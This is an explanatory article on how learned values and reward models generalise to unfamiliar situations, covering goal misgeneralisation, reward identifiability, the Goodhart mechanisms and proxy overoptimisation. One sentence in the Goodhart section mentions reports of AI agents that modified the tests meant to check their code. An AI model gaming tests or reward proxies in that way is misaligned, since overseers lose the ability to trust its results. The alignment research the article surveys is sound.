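# Do Values Carry Over to a Transformed World? Value Generalisation out of Distribution

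## What does it mean for values to generalise?

Value generalisation means extending values that people learned or stated in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. Suppose someone playing a game on a very powerful computer finds that the game has accidentally evolved a species of creatures that seem to be sentient. Most people would hesitate to switch it off, because they learned a rule against killing and this looks like killing. But the player also has options that nobody had when they learned that rule. The player could save the creatures' state and resume the game later, or save it with no intention of ever resuming. If the creatures grew from a known random seed, the player could delete them and grow identical ones. If the machine is running a second, identical copy of the game, the player could delete one copy and leave an exact double of every creature alive. Wei Dai, a computer engineer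 who writes on AI safety, posed these cases to someone who trusted gut instinct as a moral safety check. Refusing every option also carries a risk, because keeping the game running may waste resources that could do good elsewhere.

The player fully understands the rule but still has no answer. AI systems face the same difficulty because they learn values from records of human judgement and then act in situations those records do not cover.

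### The basic terms

A value, as used here, is something a person treats as worth protecting or promoting, such as honesty or the relief of suffering. A preference is narrower and ranks particular options, as when a patient would rather have a shorter life at home than a longer one in hospital. Anyone who wants to put values or preferences into a machine needs a value function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. Nobody has a complete value function for human life, so developers train a reward model, which is a value function learned from human judgements, typically from many comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. They then use its scores to train an AI system.

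Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets later, which are called "out of distribution". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors and does damage by using them in an office. The same robot, seeing a pet for the first time, might try to wash it with soap. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that such shifts are inevitable for any general-purpose system, and that nobody can avoid the problem by designing or learning a "universally correct" reward function in advance.

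A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its values in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing, and so picks up the concepts people use to praise, blame and argue. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Claude’s Constitution* that it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default for this reason. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI systems influences how well or badly aligned a model turns out, and that later training weakens this influence without removing it. Developers next train the model on demonstrations, which are examples of good responses for it to imitate, and on judgements of its own responses. In the setup that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) take as standard in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*,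 a reward model learns from human feedback, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. AI systems can also supply the demonstrations and judgements. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes how Claude writes example conversations and responses, and ranks possible answers, in light of the company's written statement of values. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* how that statement is used in both supervised and reinforcement learning. No stage involves writing down a value function that covers every case, and Anthropic allows that some of its intentions for Claude's character may fail.

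### Three kinds of failure

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a shift in inputs as one reason a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. But "acting unsafely" can mean quite different things that call for different remedies. Suppose the player hands the game to an AI agent and tells it to make sure no creature dies.

The agent may be unable to cope, so it misreads the display, issues the wrong commands and crashes the game. Ngo and colleagues call this capability misgeneralisation, and the obvious remedy is to make the agent more skilled.

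Alternatively, the agent plays the game expertly but pursues the wrong goal. Perhaps every death in its training games took place on screen, where a counter recorded it, and the agent learned to keep the counter at zero. It now herds dying creatures off screen. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues formally distinguished it from capability failure in reinforcement learning, and gave the first demonstrations, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Shah and colleagues extended the concept to any learning system in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They apply the term when the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. If the model could not have achieved the intended goal, they count the case as a capability failure.

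The distinction matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state of the world from the previous state and the agent's action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts that state's reward. Better transition predictions make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, they also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

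In other cases, nobody has settled what the right thing to do is. Suppose the computer is running out of memory, and the agent can keep the game going only by moving half the creatures to a disk from which it will probably never restore them. The agent is competent and faithful to everything the player has said on the subject, but neither of them knows whether those creatures would have died. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* assumes an intended goal with a scoring function that can grade the agent's behaviour, but here the scoring function is undefined for the agent's choice.

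Amodei and colleagues' classification of accidents does not include this possibility. It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong: the designer chose the wrong objective, had the right one but could not consult it often enough, or had the right one but the system learned badly from poor data. They put distribution shift under bad learning, where a system with perfect beliefs would have behaved correctly. But an agent could have perfect beliefs about the game, down to the state of every creature, and still not know whether storage on a disk counts as death. Asking the player helps if the player has an answer, but otherwise someone has to work one out.

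Real cases are harder to sort than invented ones. The robot that washes a pet may have failed to recognise an animal, or it may have recognised the animal and treated it as another dirty surface. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* concedes that capabilities and goals are hard to distinguish outside reinforcement learning. People can also disagree about whether a value is unsettled or one side has misunderstood it.

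### Why experience does not correct a wrong value

Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity, and overloads the power grid. The mistake is expensive, but the grid's failure exposes it, and engineers can use the result to improve the agent. Now suppose that the agent in charge of the game has concluded that the creatures' suffering does not count. Nothing it later observes will contradict that conclusion, and all its predictions about how the creatures behave when injured may be exactly right.

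AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation 2* (August 2026) that the world serves as the ground truth for empirical models, but values have no equivalent. Scientists can also abandon a concept that stops being useful. Armstrong notes in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) that scientists refined the concept of heat and dropped vitalism, the theory that a special force animates living things. An agent instructed to avoid human suffering cannot drop the concept of suffering just because a better physics doesn't use it. It has to find something for the word to mean in the new picture of the world. Armstrong holds that unlimited observation and computing power would in principle settle the empirical questions but would still leave moral choices to make.

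Work on distribution shift often assumes that the mix of situations changes while the right answer to any given situation stays the same. If x is a situation, y is the correct output for it, and p₀ and p₁ are the distributions in training and in later use, this assumption, called covariate shift, is p₀(y | x) = p₁(y | x). Amodei and colleagues regard it as a very strong assumption that can't be tested with the data available. For a factual question, the missing values of y at least exist and usually become known in time, but a moral verdict can come only from somebody's judgement, and for a sufficiently strange x people may have no judgement to give, or several that conflict.

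Evidence does help with many disputes about values, because they rest partly on factual questions, such as whether the creatures feel pain. An AI system can also learn from people's complaints and regrets. But a complaint is evidence of what someone now thinks, and part of the question is whether people's reactions in strange circumstances deserve trust. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts to discover, would add that an extension of a value can be mistaken, but even if they are right, nobody has an instrument that detects the mistake.

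Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, doubts that there is always a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to a new case. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, where different ways of refining the same starting values may lead to different verdicts. People may still care a great deal that the extension follows their own way of reasoning, which they could not fully describe. Teaching an AI system to do this might then be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture.

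Carlsmith suggests that when it is unclear whether a concept applies, the stakes are often lower too. A self-replicating pattern in a simple computer simulation is a doubtful example of life, and whatever makes it doubtful also gives someone who values life less reason to worry about it. The stakes are higher with manipulation. An AI system that can predict how a person will respond to each possible wording has to choose one, but people developed the ordinary distinction between persuasion and manipulation when no speaker could make such predictions. Carlsmith thinks that systematic errors about what counts as manipulation could be catastrophic.

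### How the idea developed

Statisticians had studied distribution shift for years before Amodei and colleagues made it one of their five practical problems in AI safety. They wanted a system in a new environment to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or ask for help. They also pointed out that people face the same difficulty when they first fly an aeroplane, visit a very different country or look after children, and that noticing one's own ignorance is a valuable and rather rare skill. Their comparison concerned people's competence in new situations and did not address their values.

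Wei Dai extended the comparison to values in 2018. Machine learning systems go wrong on unfamiliar inputs and on adversarial ones, which are designed to fool them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human value functions to be different. Dai had earlier assumed that people have something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but came to think that people may behave sensibly only within a small, poorly marked region of possible situations and badly all around it. If so, the human treated as the source of correct answers can go out of distribution too.

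One reader asked how human values could be misaligned with themselves if they define the target. Dai had no formal answer, but replied that a person's value function may respond more or less at random in unfamiliar situations, and that it seems wrong to treat random responses as the person's real values and maximise them. This is a good reason to distrust first reactions to very strange cases, but it leaves open what should replace them.

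Armstrong took up that question from 2020, starting with what he called model splintering, the breakdown of concepts when an agent moves from one world model to another. The proposed response was concept extrapolation. A 2023 primer that Armstrong co-wrote, *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues), defines this as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. When the concept is a value, the primer calls this value extrapolation, an earlier name for value generalisation. Armstrong chose to study the step from one imperfect model to the next rather than search for a theory of value that would hold in every possible world. He argued that people already extend their rules of thumb this way, and that no ideal theory exists in a form that anyone could program.

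In August 2026 Armstrong relaunched the work as a programme on value generalisation, arguing that alignment is impossible without it. *Value generalisation 2* distinguishes three kinds of generalisation. In naive generalisation, a system stretches its existing categories over new cases. In guided generalisation, people keep correcting the system. In explicit generalisation, which is the programme's aim, the system extends concepts robustly by itself. It would first recognise that its situation is unfamiliar in a way that bears on values, then select the relevant concepts, and finally reach a verdict and criticise it.

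Readers asked what the research would involve and how anyone would verify success. Armstrong withheld some details, but he replied that a good theory would let people test, and partly prove, that a system generalises human values at least as well as any human would. This test uses human performance in place of the missing ground truth, so it can be no better than people's own ability to extend their values.

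Armstrong is seeking funding for the programme and leans towards a commercial venture, so he has an interest in the claim that the work is indispensable. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* favours a company mainly because the methods would make AI systems more capable as well as better aligned, and a company can keep them private. Armstrong expects the profit motive to work against this secrecy and proposes that an independent ethics board own the intellectual property. He also says that the case for the programme rests on a judgement call that many different failures form one problem researchers can attack directly.

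## Why do ordinary cases leave unusual ones undecided?

Suppose an AI assistant looks after an elderly parent and has to learn what is good for them. It scores each week on the parent's contentment and contact with the family, in that order. It has learned that the parent prefers a week scored (8, 7) to one scored (6, 6), and one scored (6, 6) to one scored (3, 2). At least three value functions fit this evidence: contentment alone, contact alone, and the average of the two.

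Then a company releases a device that makes people blissfully content and uninterested in seeing anyone. The assistant must choose between a week with the device, scored (20, 0), and an ordinary week, scored (6, 7).

| Week | Contentment alone | Contact alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Device (20, 0) | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary (6, 7) | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

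The candidates all rank the three familiar weeks in the same order, but contentment alone and the average rank the device above the ordinary week, while contact alone ranks the ordinary week higher. This is underdetermination, where the evidence fits several value functions that rank new cases differently.

The average treats a point of contentment as worth exactly as much as a point of contact. Nothing the parent has expressed supports that, so the average is not a neutral compromise. Let w be the weight on contentment and 1 − w the weight on contact. Every w from 0 to 1 fits the parent's two preferences. The device scores 20w and the ordinary week scores 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w, so the device wins whenever w is more than 1/3.

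More evidence of the same kind would not help. Contentment and contact have always risen and fallen together, perhaps because family visits made the parent content, so all three candidates would judge a thousand more comparisons like these correctly. Developers of reward models face the same difficulty. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not imply good alignment in use, and that combining several reward models makes them more robust under distribution shift but does not remove every blind spot.

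The three candidates disagree about the device because it raises one score and lowers the other. Unfamiliarity alone would not make them disagree, since all three would prefer a device that scored (20, 9) to any week the parent has known. The assistant could therefore ask about a smaller trade-off, such as whether the parent would prefer a week scored (8, 4) or one scored (4, 6). The parent would prefer (8, 4) if w is more than 1/3, the same threshold as for the device, so the answer would settle both choices. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes a similar method for robots. They would use statistical patterns in their teaching data to find the features that the data leaves unsettled, then direct people's attention to those features.

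But an answer about (8, 4) settles the choice about the device only if the weights stay the same everywhere. The parent might give up some contact for more contentment and still refuse any life with no contact. To find out, the assistant would have to ask about a life the parent has never lived and may not be able to judge.

### How a child learns "happiness"

People may acquire concepts in much the same way. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) imagines a child who sees a millionaire with a loving family and hears her father say that the man must be very happy. She sees a prisoner in chronic pain, and her mother says that he must be very sad. After enough examples she can use the word "happy", but nobody has told her whether it refers to being satisfied with one's life, feeling pleasant emotions or finding life meaningful.

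Surveys show that different aspects of happiness don't always go together. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Suppose someone asks the child whether a satisfied but seldom joyful Finn is happier than a joyful but less satisfied Costa Rican. She will have an opinion, and Alexander suspects that it will depend on random variation in how she learned the word. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that their concepts of it differ slightly. Alexander admits he doesn't know how children really learn, so this is an illustration, not a finding about child development.

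Alexander thinks moral theories agree on ordinary cases. Utilitarians, who want to maximise well-being, agree with religious believers and with people who follow strict moral rules that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. People find a theory plausible largely because it fits such judgements, but these theories all fit them, so the fit is little reason to trust one theory over another in unusual cases. If their followers had unlimited power, they would create very different worlds. In Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer has everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

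The essay takes its title from *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), which explains why the person who scores highest on one measure rarely scores highest on another measure correlated with it. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 will be three above. Some of those 500 are likely to be very conscientious too, and the richest of them will be richer than any of the ten. On a scatter plot of intelligence and wealth, the points form an ellipse whose rightmost point is not its highest.

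In cases like these, the person who scores highest on one measure still does well on the other. The person with the strongest arm, for example, usually has a good grip. Alexander doubts that morality works this way, because a universe of euphoric nervous tissue, the best outcome on one moral view, is "completely abominable" on others rather than second best. He suggests the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area as a better picture. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. A passenger who has only travelled the shared stretch has had no reason to choose between the two lines.

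The two pictures differ in how much harm a mistake can do. If the assistant had to choose between (10, 8) and (9, 10), picking the wrong candidate value function would lose the parent at most two points. With the device, the same mistake could give the parent the best week ever by one measure and the worst by the other, and an assistant that searches for high scores is likely to find such options.

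The train map also describes conflict within one person. Alexander's own intuitions follow all the lines at once, so every destination beyond the split feels wrong to him. Utilitarianism gives him little trouble as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it became easy, one version of the theory would require creating enormous numbers of people and another would require preventing births, and he finds both awful.

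Moral realists need not accept all of this. Alexander allows that the problem arises only for people who, like him, think that morality depends on what people mean by it. An ethical naturalist, who thinks that moral facts are part of the natural world, could point to the word "healthy". Children learn it from obvious cases of sickness and health, yet doctors have discovered that someone who feels well can have dangerously high blood pressure. An underlying condition of the body explained the obvious cases, and studying it settled the less obvious ones. If something similar lies behind the word "good", one of the train lines is the right one. But a learner who has only verdicts about the shared stretch still can't tell which.

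Some correlations also survive at the extremes. A baseball that leaves the pitcher's hand very fast will cross the plate fast, because it is the same ball. Even a looser correlation is useful, and *Why the tails come apart* points out that someone 6′11″ tall is still likely to be better at basketball than someone 6′4″. The assistant could expect a new kind of family holiday to raise both contact and contentment, because it would work the same way the visits did. The device produces contentment in a different way, so the old correlation is no guide to its effects. Knowing what caused a correlation, as well as how strong it was, helps predict whether it will last.

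Nearly everyone in a modern city still condemns murder, though life there is very unlike the conditions in which people first formed moral rules. The train map doesn't show how far away the split is or how many questions it affects. One reader of Alexander's essay concluded that people should keep the world within the region where their moral rules work and extend that region gradually. This would help only if somebody could control how fast the world changes.

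### What data about rewards leaves open

In simple settings, researchers can work out exactly which value functions the data cannot separate. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does this for several kinds of data, including people's behaviour and their comparisons between sequences of events. A reward function, in this paper, is a value function that assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Let R\* be the true reward function and f(R\*) the data it would produce. Partial identifiability means that, even with unlimited data, a learner can only narrow the possibilities to the reward functions R for which f(R) = f(R\*).

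Let g(R) be whatever the designers want to work out from the reward function R, such as the best plan. The ambiguity in R is harmless if every R that fits the data also gives the right result, meaning that f(R) = f(R\*) implies g(R) = g(R\*).

One harmless ambiguity is called potential shaping. If an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, potential shaping replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

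R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives each state an arbitrary number and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards. It is like paying the assistant a bonus whenever it enters the garden and taking the bonus back when it leaves. Over a whole run the payments cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best plan stays the same. Nobody could detect the bonus by watching an agent that follows the best plan, but nobody who only wants the plan needs to.

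Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose that when a carer invites the family, they visit half the time and telephone the other half. A visit is worth 8 and a call 4, so an invitation is worth 6 on average. A different reward function values a visit at 0 and a call at 12, which also averages 6. If the alternative is an afternoon of television worth 5, inviting the family is the better choice under both reward functions, so the carer's behaviour fits both.

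Now the family moves next door and visits nine times out of ten. Under the true reward function, an invitation is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. Under the rival it is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so an assistant that had learned the rival would turn on the television. Other rivals are worse. If a visit is worth −14 and a call is worth 26, an invitation still averages 6 before the move but is worth −10 afterwards. The move changes only the probabilities, without any change in the parent's values or any new invention.

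Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any data that depends only on the expected long-run reward of each action, as behaviour does in the standard models. Some actions have consequences whose probabilities are different in the new environment. Whatever expected rewards we assign to those actions there, some reward function gives them those values and still fits all the old data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that such data is too ambiguous to guarantee that a learned reward function will transfer.

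In the family's case there is an easy remedy, which is to ask the parent whether a visit is better than a call. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short sequences of events can reveal the reward for everything that could happen in the training environment. They assume that people choose the better sequence more reliably when the difference is large. If G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of two sequences, the probability of preferring the second is

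exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where β measures how reliable the person is. With enough repetitions, the frequency of mistakes reveals the strength of the preference. Oddly, a person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show only which sequence was better and not by how much. But even ideal comparisons leave the reward undetermined for events that could not happen in the training environment, such as a week with a device that did not yet exist.

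These results assume small, fully observable worlds, unlimited data, and people who choose exactly as the model says they do. The result about new environments also requires that the reward can depend on what an action leads to. If designers assume that only the current state and the action matter, they rule out rivals like the ones above, though some potential shaping usually remains. Skalse and colleagues caution that this assumption may not be warranted. The assumption would be wrong for the invitation, which matters because of what follows it.

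Observing the same person in more than one environment can also settle what their values imply in unusual cases. Earlier researchers found a condition under which two environments are enough if the learner knows exactly how the person would act in each. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition is too weak when the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations.

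Their counterexample has one good state and one neutral state. In one environment, the expert's actions have no effect on which state comes next, so its behaviour gives no evidence about the reward. In the other, one action has a very slight effect. The two environments meet the earlier condition, but a reward function with the sign reversed, so that the good state counts as bad, fits the behaviour almost perfectly. An agent that uses this reward function in a third environment, where actions control what happens, will steer away from the good state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, and prove that if the difference is large enough, a reward function that fits both closely will also work in any other environment with the same states and actions.

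Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments to observe the expert in. It tries each available environment in turn, then concentrates on those where it would learn most about the parts of the reward function it is still unsure of. In their experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward function with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. For environments outside the available set, their guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations may not remove.

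Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the parent cares about privacy but the assistant records only contentment and contact, the assistant cannot represent the concern for privacy, wherever it observes the parent. This limitation is serious when technology changes, because a new device can make something matter that nobody had thought to record.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

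All these methods assume some rule for how people turn their goals into actions, such as choosing the best option or making mistakes in a known pattern, but real people have systematic biases, which nobody can fully describe. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a learner could infer without such a rule.

They assume that the assistant already knows what the parent would do in every possible situation, and call this complete pattern of behaviour π. The parent has a reward function R and a "planner" p, which covers all the reasoning, habits and biases that turn R into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The assistant wants to find R. But for any reward function, some planner produces π, since a planner could ignore the reward function and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.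 Watching the parent in more situations would not help, because π already covers all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the unlikely pair. Both goals explain the call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

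When explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to produce π, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Some absurd explanations need programs barely longer than that. One is that the parent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the parent's only goal is to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. An equally simple one is that the parent wants to avoid everything they do and fails every time.

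Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its mirror image, because their programs have almost the same length. Every planner p has an opposite planner −p that treats each reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice and so gives the same policy π as applying p to R. For example, if the sensible explanation is that the parent loves their family but sometimes forgets to ring, the mirror image is that the parent detests their family and is extremely bad at avoiding them.

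The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A full account of someone's biases would have to include their exact sizes and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

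These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long. But human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might contain the person's real goals and biases, in which case the conjecture would be false. Even then, the mirror image would remain a problem, because it would be only slightly longer than the shortest explanation.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One is that people are usually better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite, which rules out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider it promising for a learner to start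 by assuming that people are nearly rational and then adjust for their systematic errors.

An observer could also look inside the decision-maker. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know what each part of the program represented, and nothing in a brain indicates what its parts represent.

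A designer might also assume that regret is a sign of a mistake. When the parent says they wish they had rung their daughter, the assistant would treat the missed call as a mistake and contact with her as a goal. This assumption would settle many ordinary cases, but the device could undermine it, because a parent who is always perfectly content may never regret a missed call.

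## Why does optimisation make the gaps matter?

An assistant that wrongly scores weeks by contentment alone does no harm while it only copies human carers, because no carer has ever bought the device. Once the assistant optimises, meaning it searches for the option with the highest score, an error that had almost never affected anyone can affect every decision.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A language model gives a good answer to a question 49% of the time, a mediocre answer 49% of the time and a bad answer 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives some credit for an irrelevant feature that the bad answer has a lot of, so it scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who tested the reward model on pairs of typical answers would find it reliable, since the bad answer would rarely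 come up. But a system trained to get the highest score would give the bad answer every time.

Developers can also optimise more gently with best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They end up with the bad answer whenever it is among the n, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Answers generated (n) | Chance of picking the bad answer | Average score | Average true value |
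|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Going from one answer to four helps because the reward model scores good answers higher than mediocre ones. After that, extra answers mostly make the bad one more likely to appear. The score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would not know when to stop adding answers.

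### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what someone values. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) describes a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first its research improves, but eventually its members publish many variations of the same paper.

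In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is only an imperfect guide, as height is to skill at basketball.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the value but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against that reward model produces longer answers that are no better.

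In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy. The language models in that 2022 experiment were too weak to do this, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions recent reports of AI agents that modified the tests meant to check their code.

Extremal Goodhart bears most directly on value generalisation. It occurs when optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the proxy tracked the value, as happens when the assistant chooses the device. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The proxy can stop tracking the value abruptly, so good results from moderate optimisation give little warning.

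### When a high score is still good news

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let V be an option's true value, E the error in measuring it, and U = V + E its proxy score. Suppose that V and E are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Among options that score u,

expected V = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If the standard deviations of V and E are 1 and 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25, and the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. An option that scores 5 is therefore worth 4 on average. Only about one option in 250,000 scores that high, and such options are far better than the average option, which is worth 0. Optimisation does no harm here. High-scoring options are worth less than their scores on average, but anyone who knows the variances can correct for this by multiplying every score by 0.8.

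Suppose instead that the errors have the same standard deviation but are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The last column below uses a standard example, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Proxy score U | Expected V with normal errors | Expected V with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 |
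| 10 | 8 | 0.4 |

An option with a very high score is probably exceptionally good if the scoring errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, it is probably an ordinary option with a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, an option's expected value falls back to the average as the score required of it rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determine whether over-optimising is useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form).

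In the table, expected V never falls below the average of zero, but it can if the error depends on the value. Suppose a week with the device scores 20 but has a true value of −5. The error of 25 is so large because the device damages things that contentment does not measure. A correction learned from ordinary weeks, such as multiplying the score by 0.8, would not help, since the device would still score 16.

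Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that true quality under optimisation can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

### What a proxy leaves out

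Many proxies go wrong because they omit things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world but tells an AI system about only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. The researchers prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts towards its score.

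Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four features cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the sum is 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, the sum of all four features rises at first, reaching 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues to roughly (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the sum is only 14.1.

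Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to cause such a loss. Neth objects that in practice there may be a limit to how low value can fall. In Neth's example, someone values happiness plus beauty, neither of which can be negative, and a system maximises happiness alone. It ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Neth adds that the theorem's condition rules out any value function with a worst possible level, although proxies can do damage there too. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to when harm will occur, but optimising a proxy can drain the features it omits even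 where the theorem does not apply.

Listing every feature is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, it has to give up some of one to get more of the other. The paper shows that for any such compromise, however lopsided, some value function increases with both features and ranks that compromise highest. One of these value functions leads the system to serve as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers.

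### Small errors and large regrets

Developers can test a reward model by measuring its error rate on a sample of cases. After optimisation, the important measure is regret, the difference between the best true value the system could have achieved and the true value it did achieve. A low error rate does not guarantee low regret, because the test covers typical cases and the optimiser picks an exceptional one.

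Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. The agent's value function matches these values for the first three settings but assigns 1 to the collision. The agent will therefore choose the collision, even though its value function is right about three of the four settings. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, so a value function could be right about 99.9999% of them and still lead the agent to choose the worst one.

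They prove that if people regard no state of a finite world as perfect, any test that tolerates a single wrong score can let through a value function like this. In a continuous world, no tolerance is strict enough, because someone could always add a spike at the worst state to the true value function and make it thin enough to pass the test. A sufficiently powerful optimiser would find that spike.

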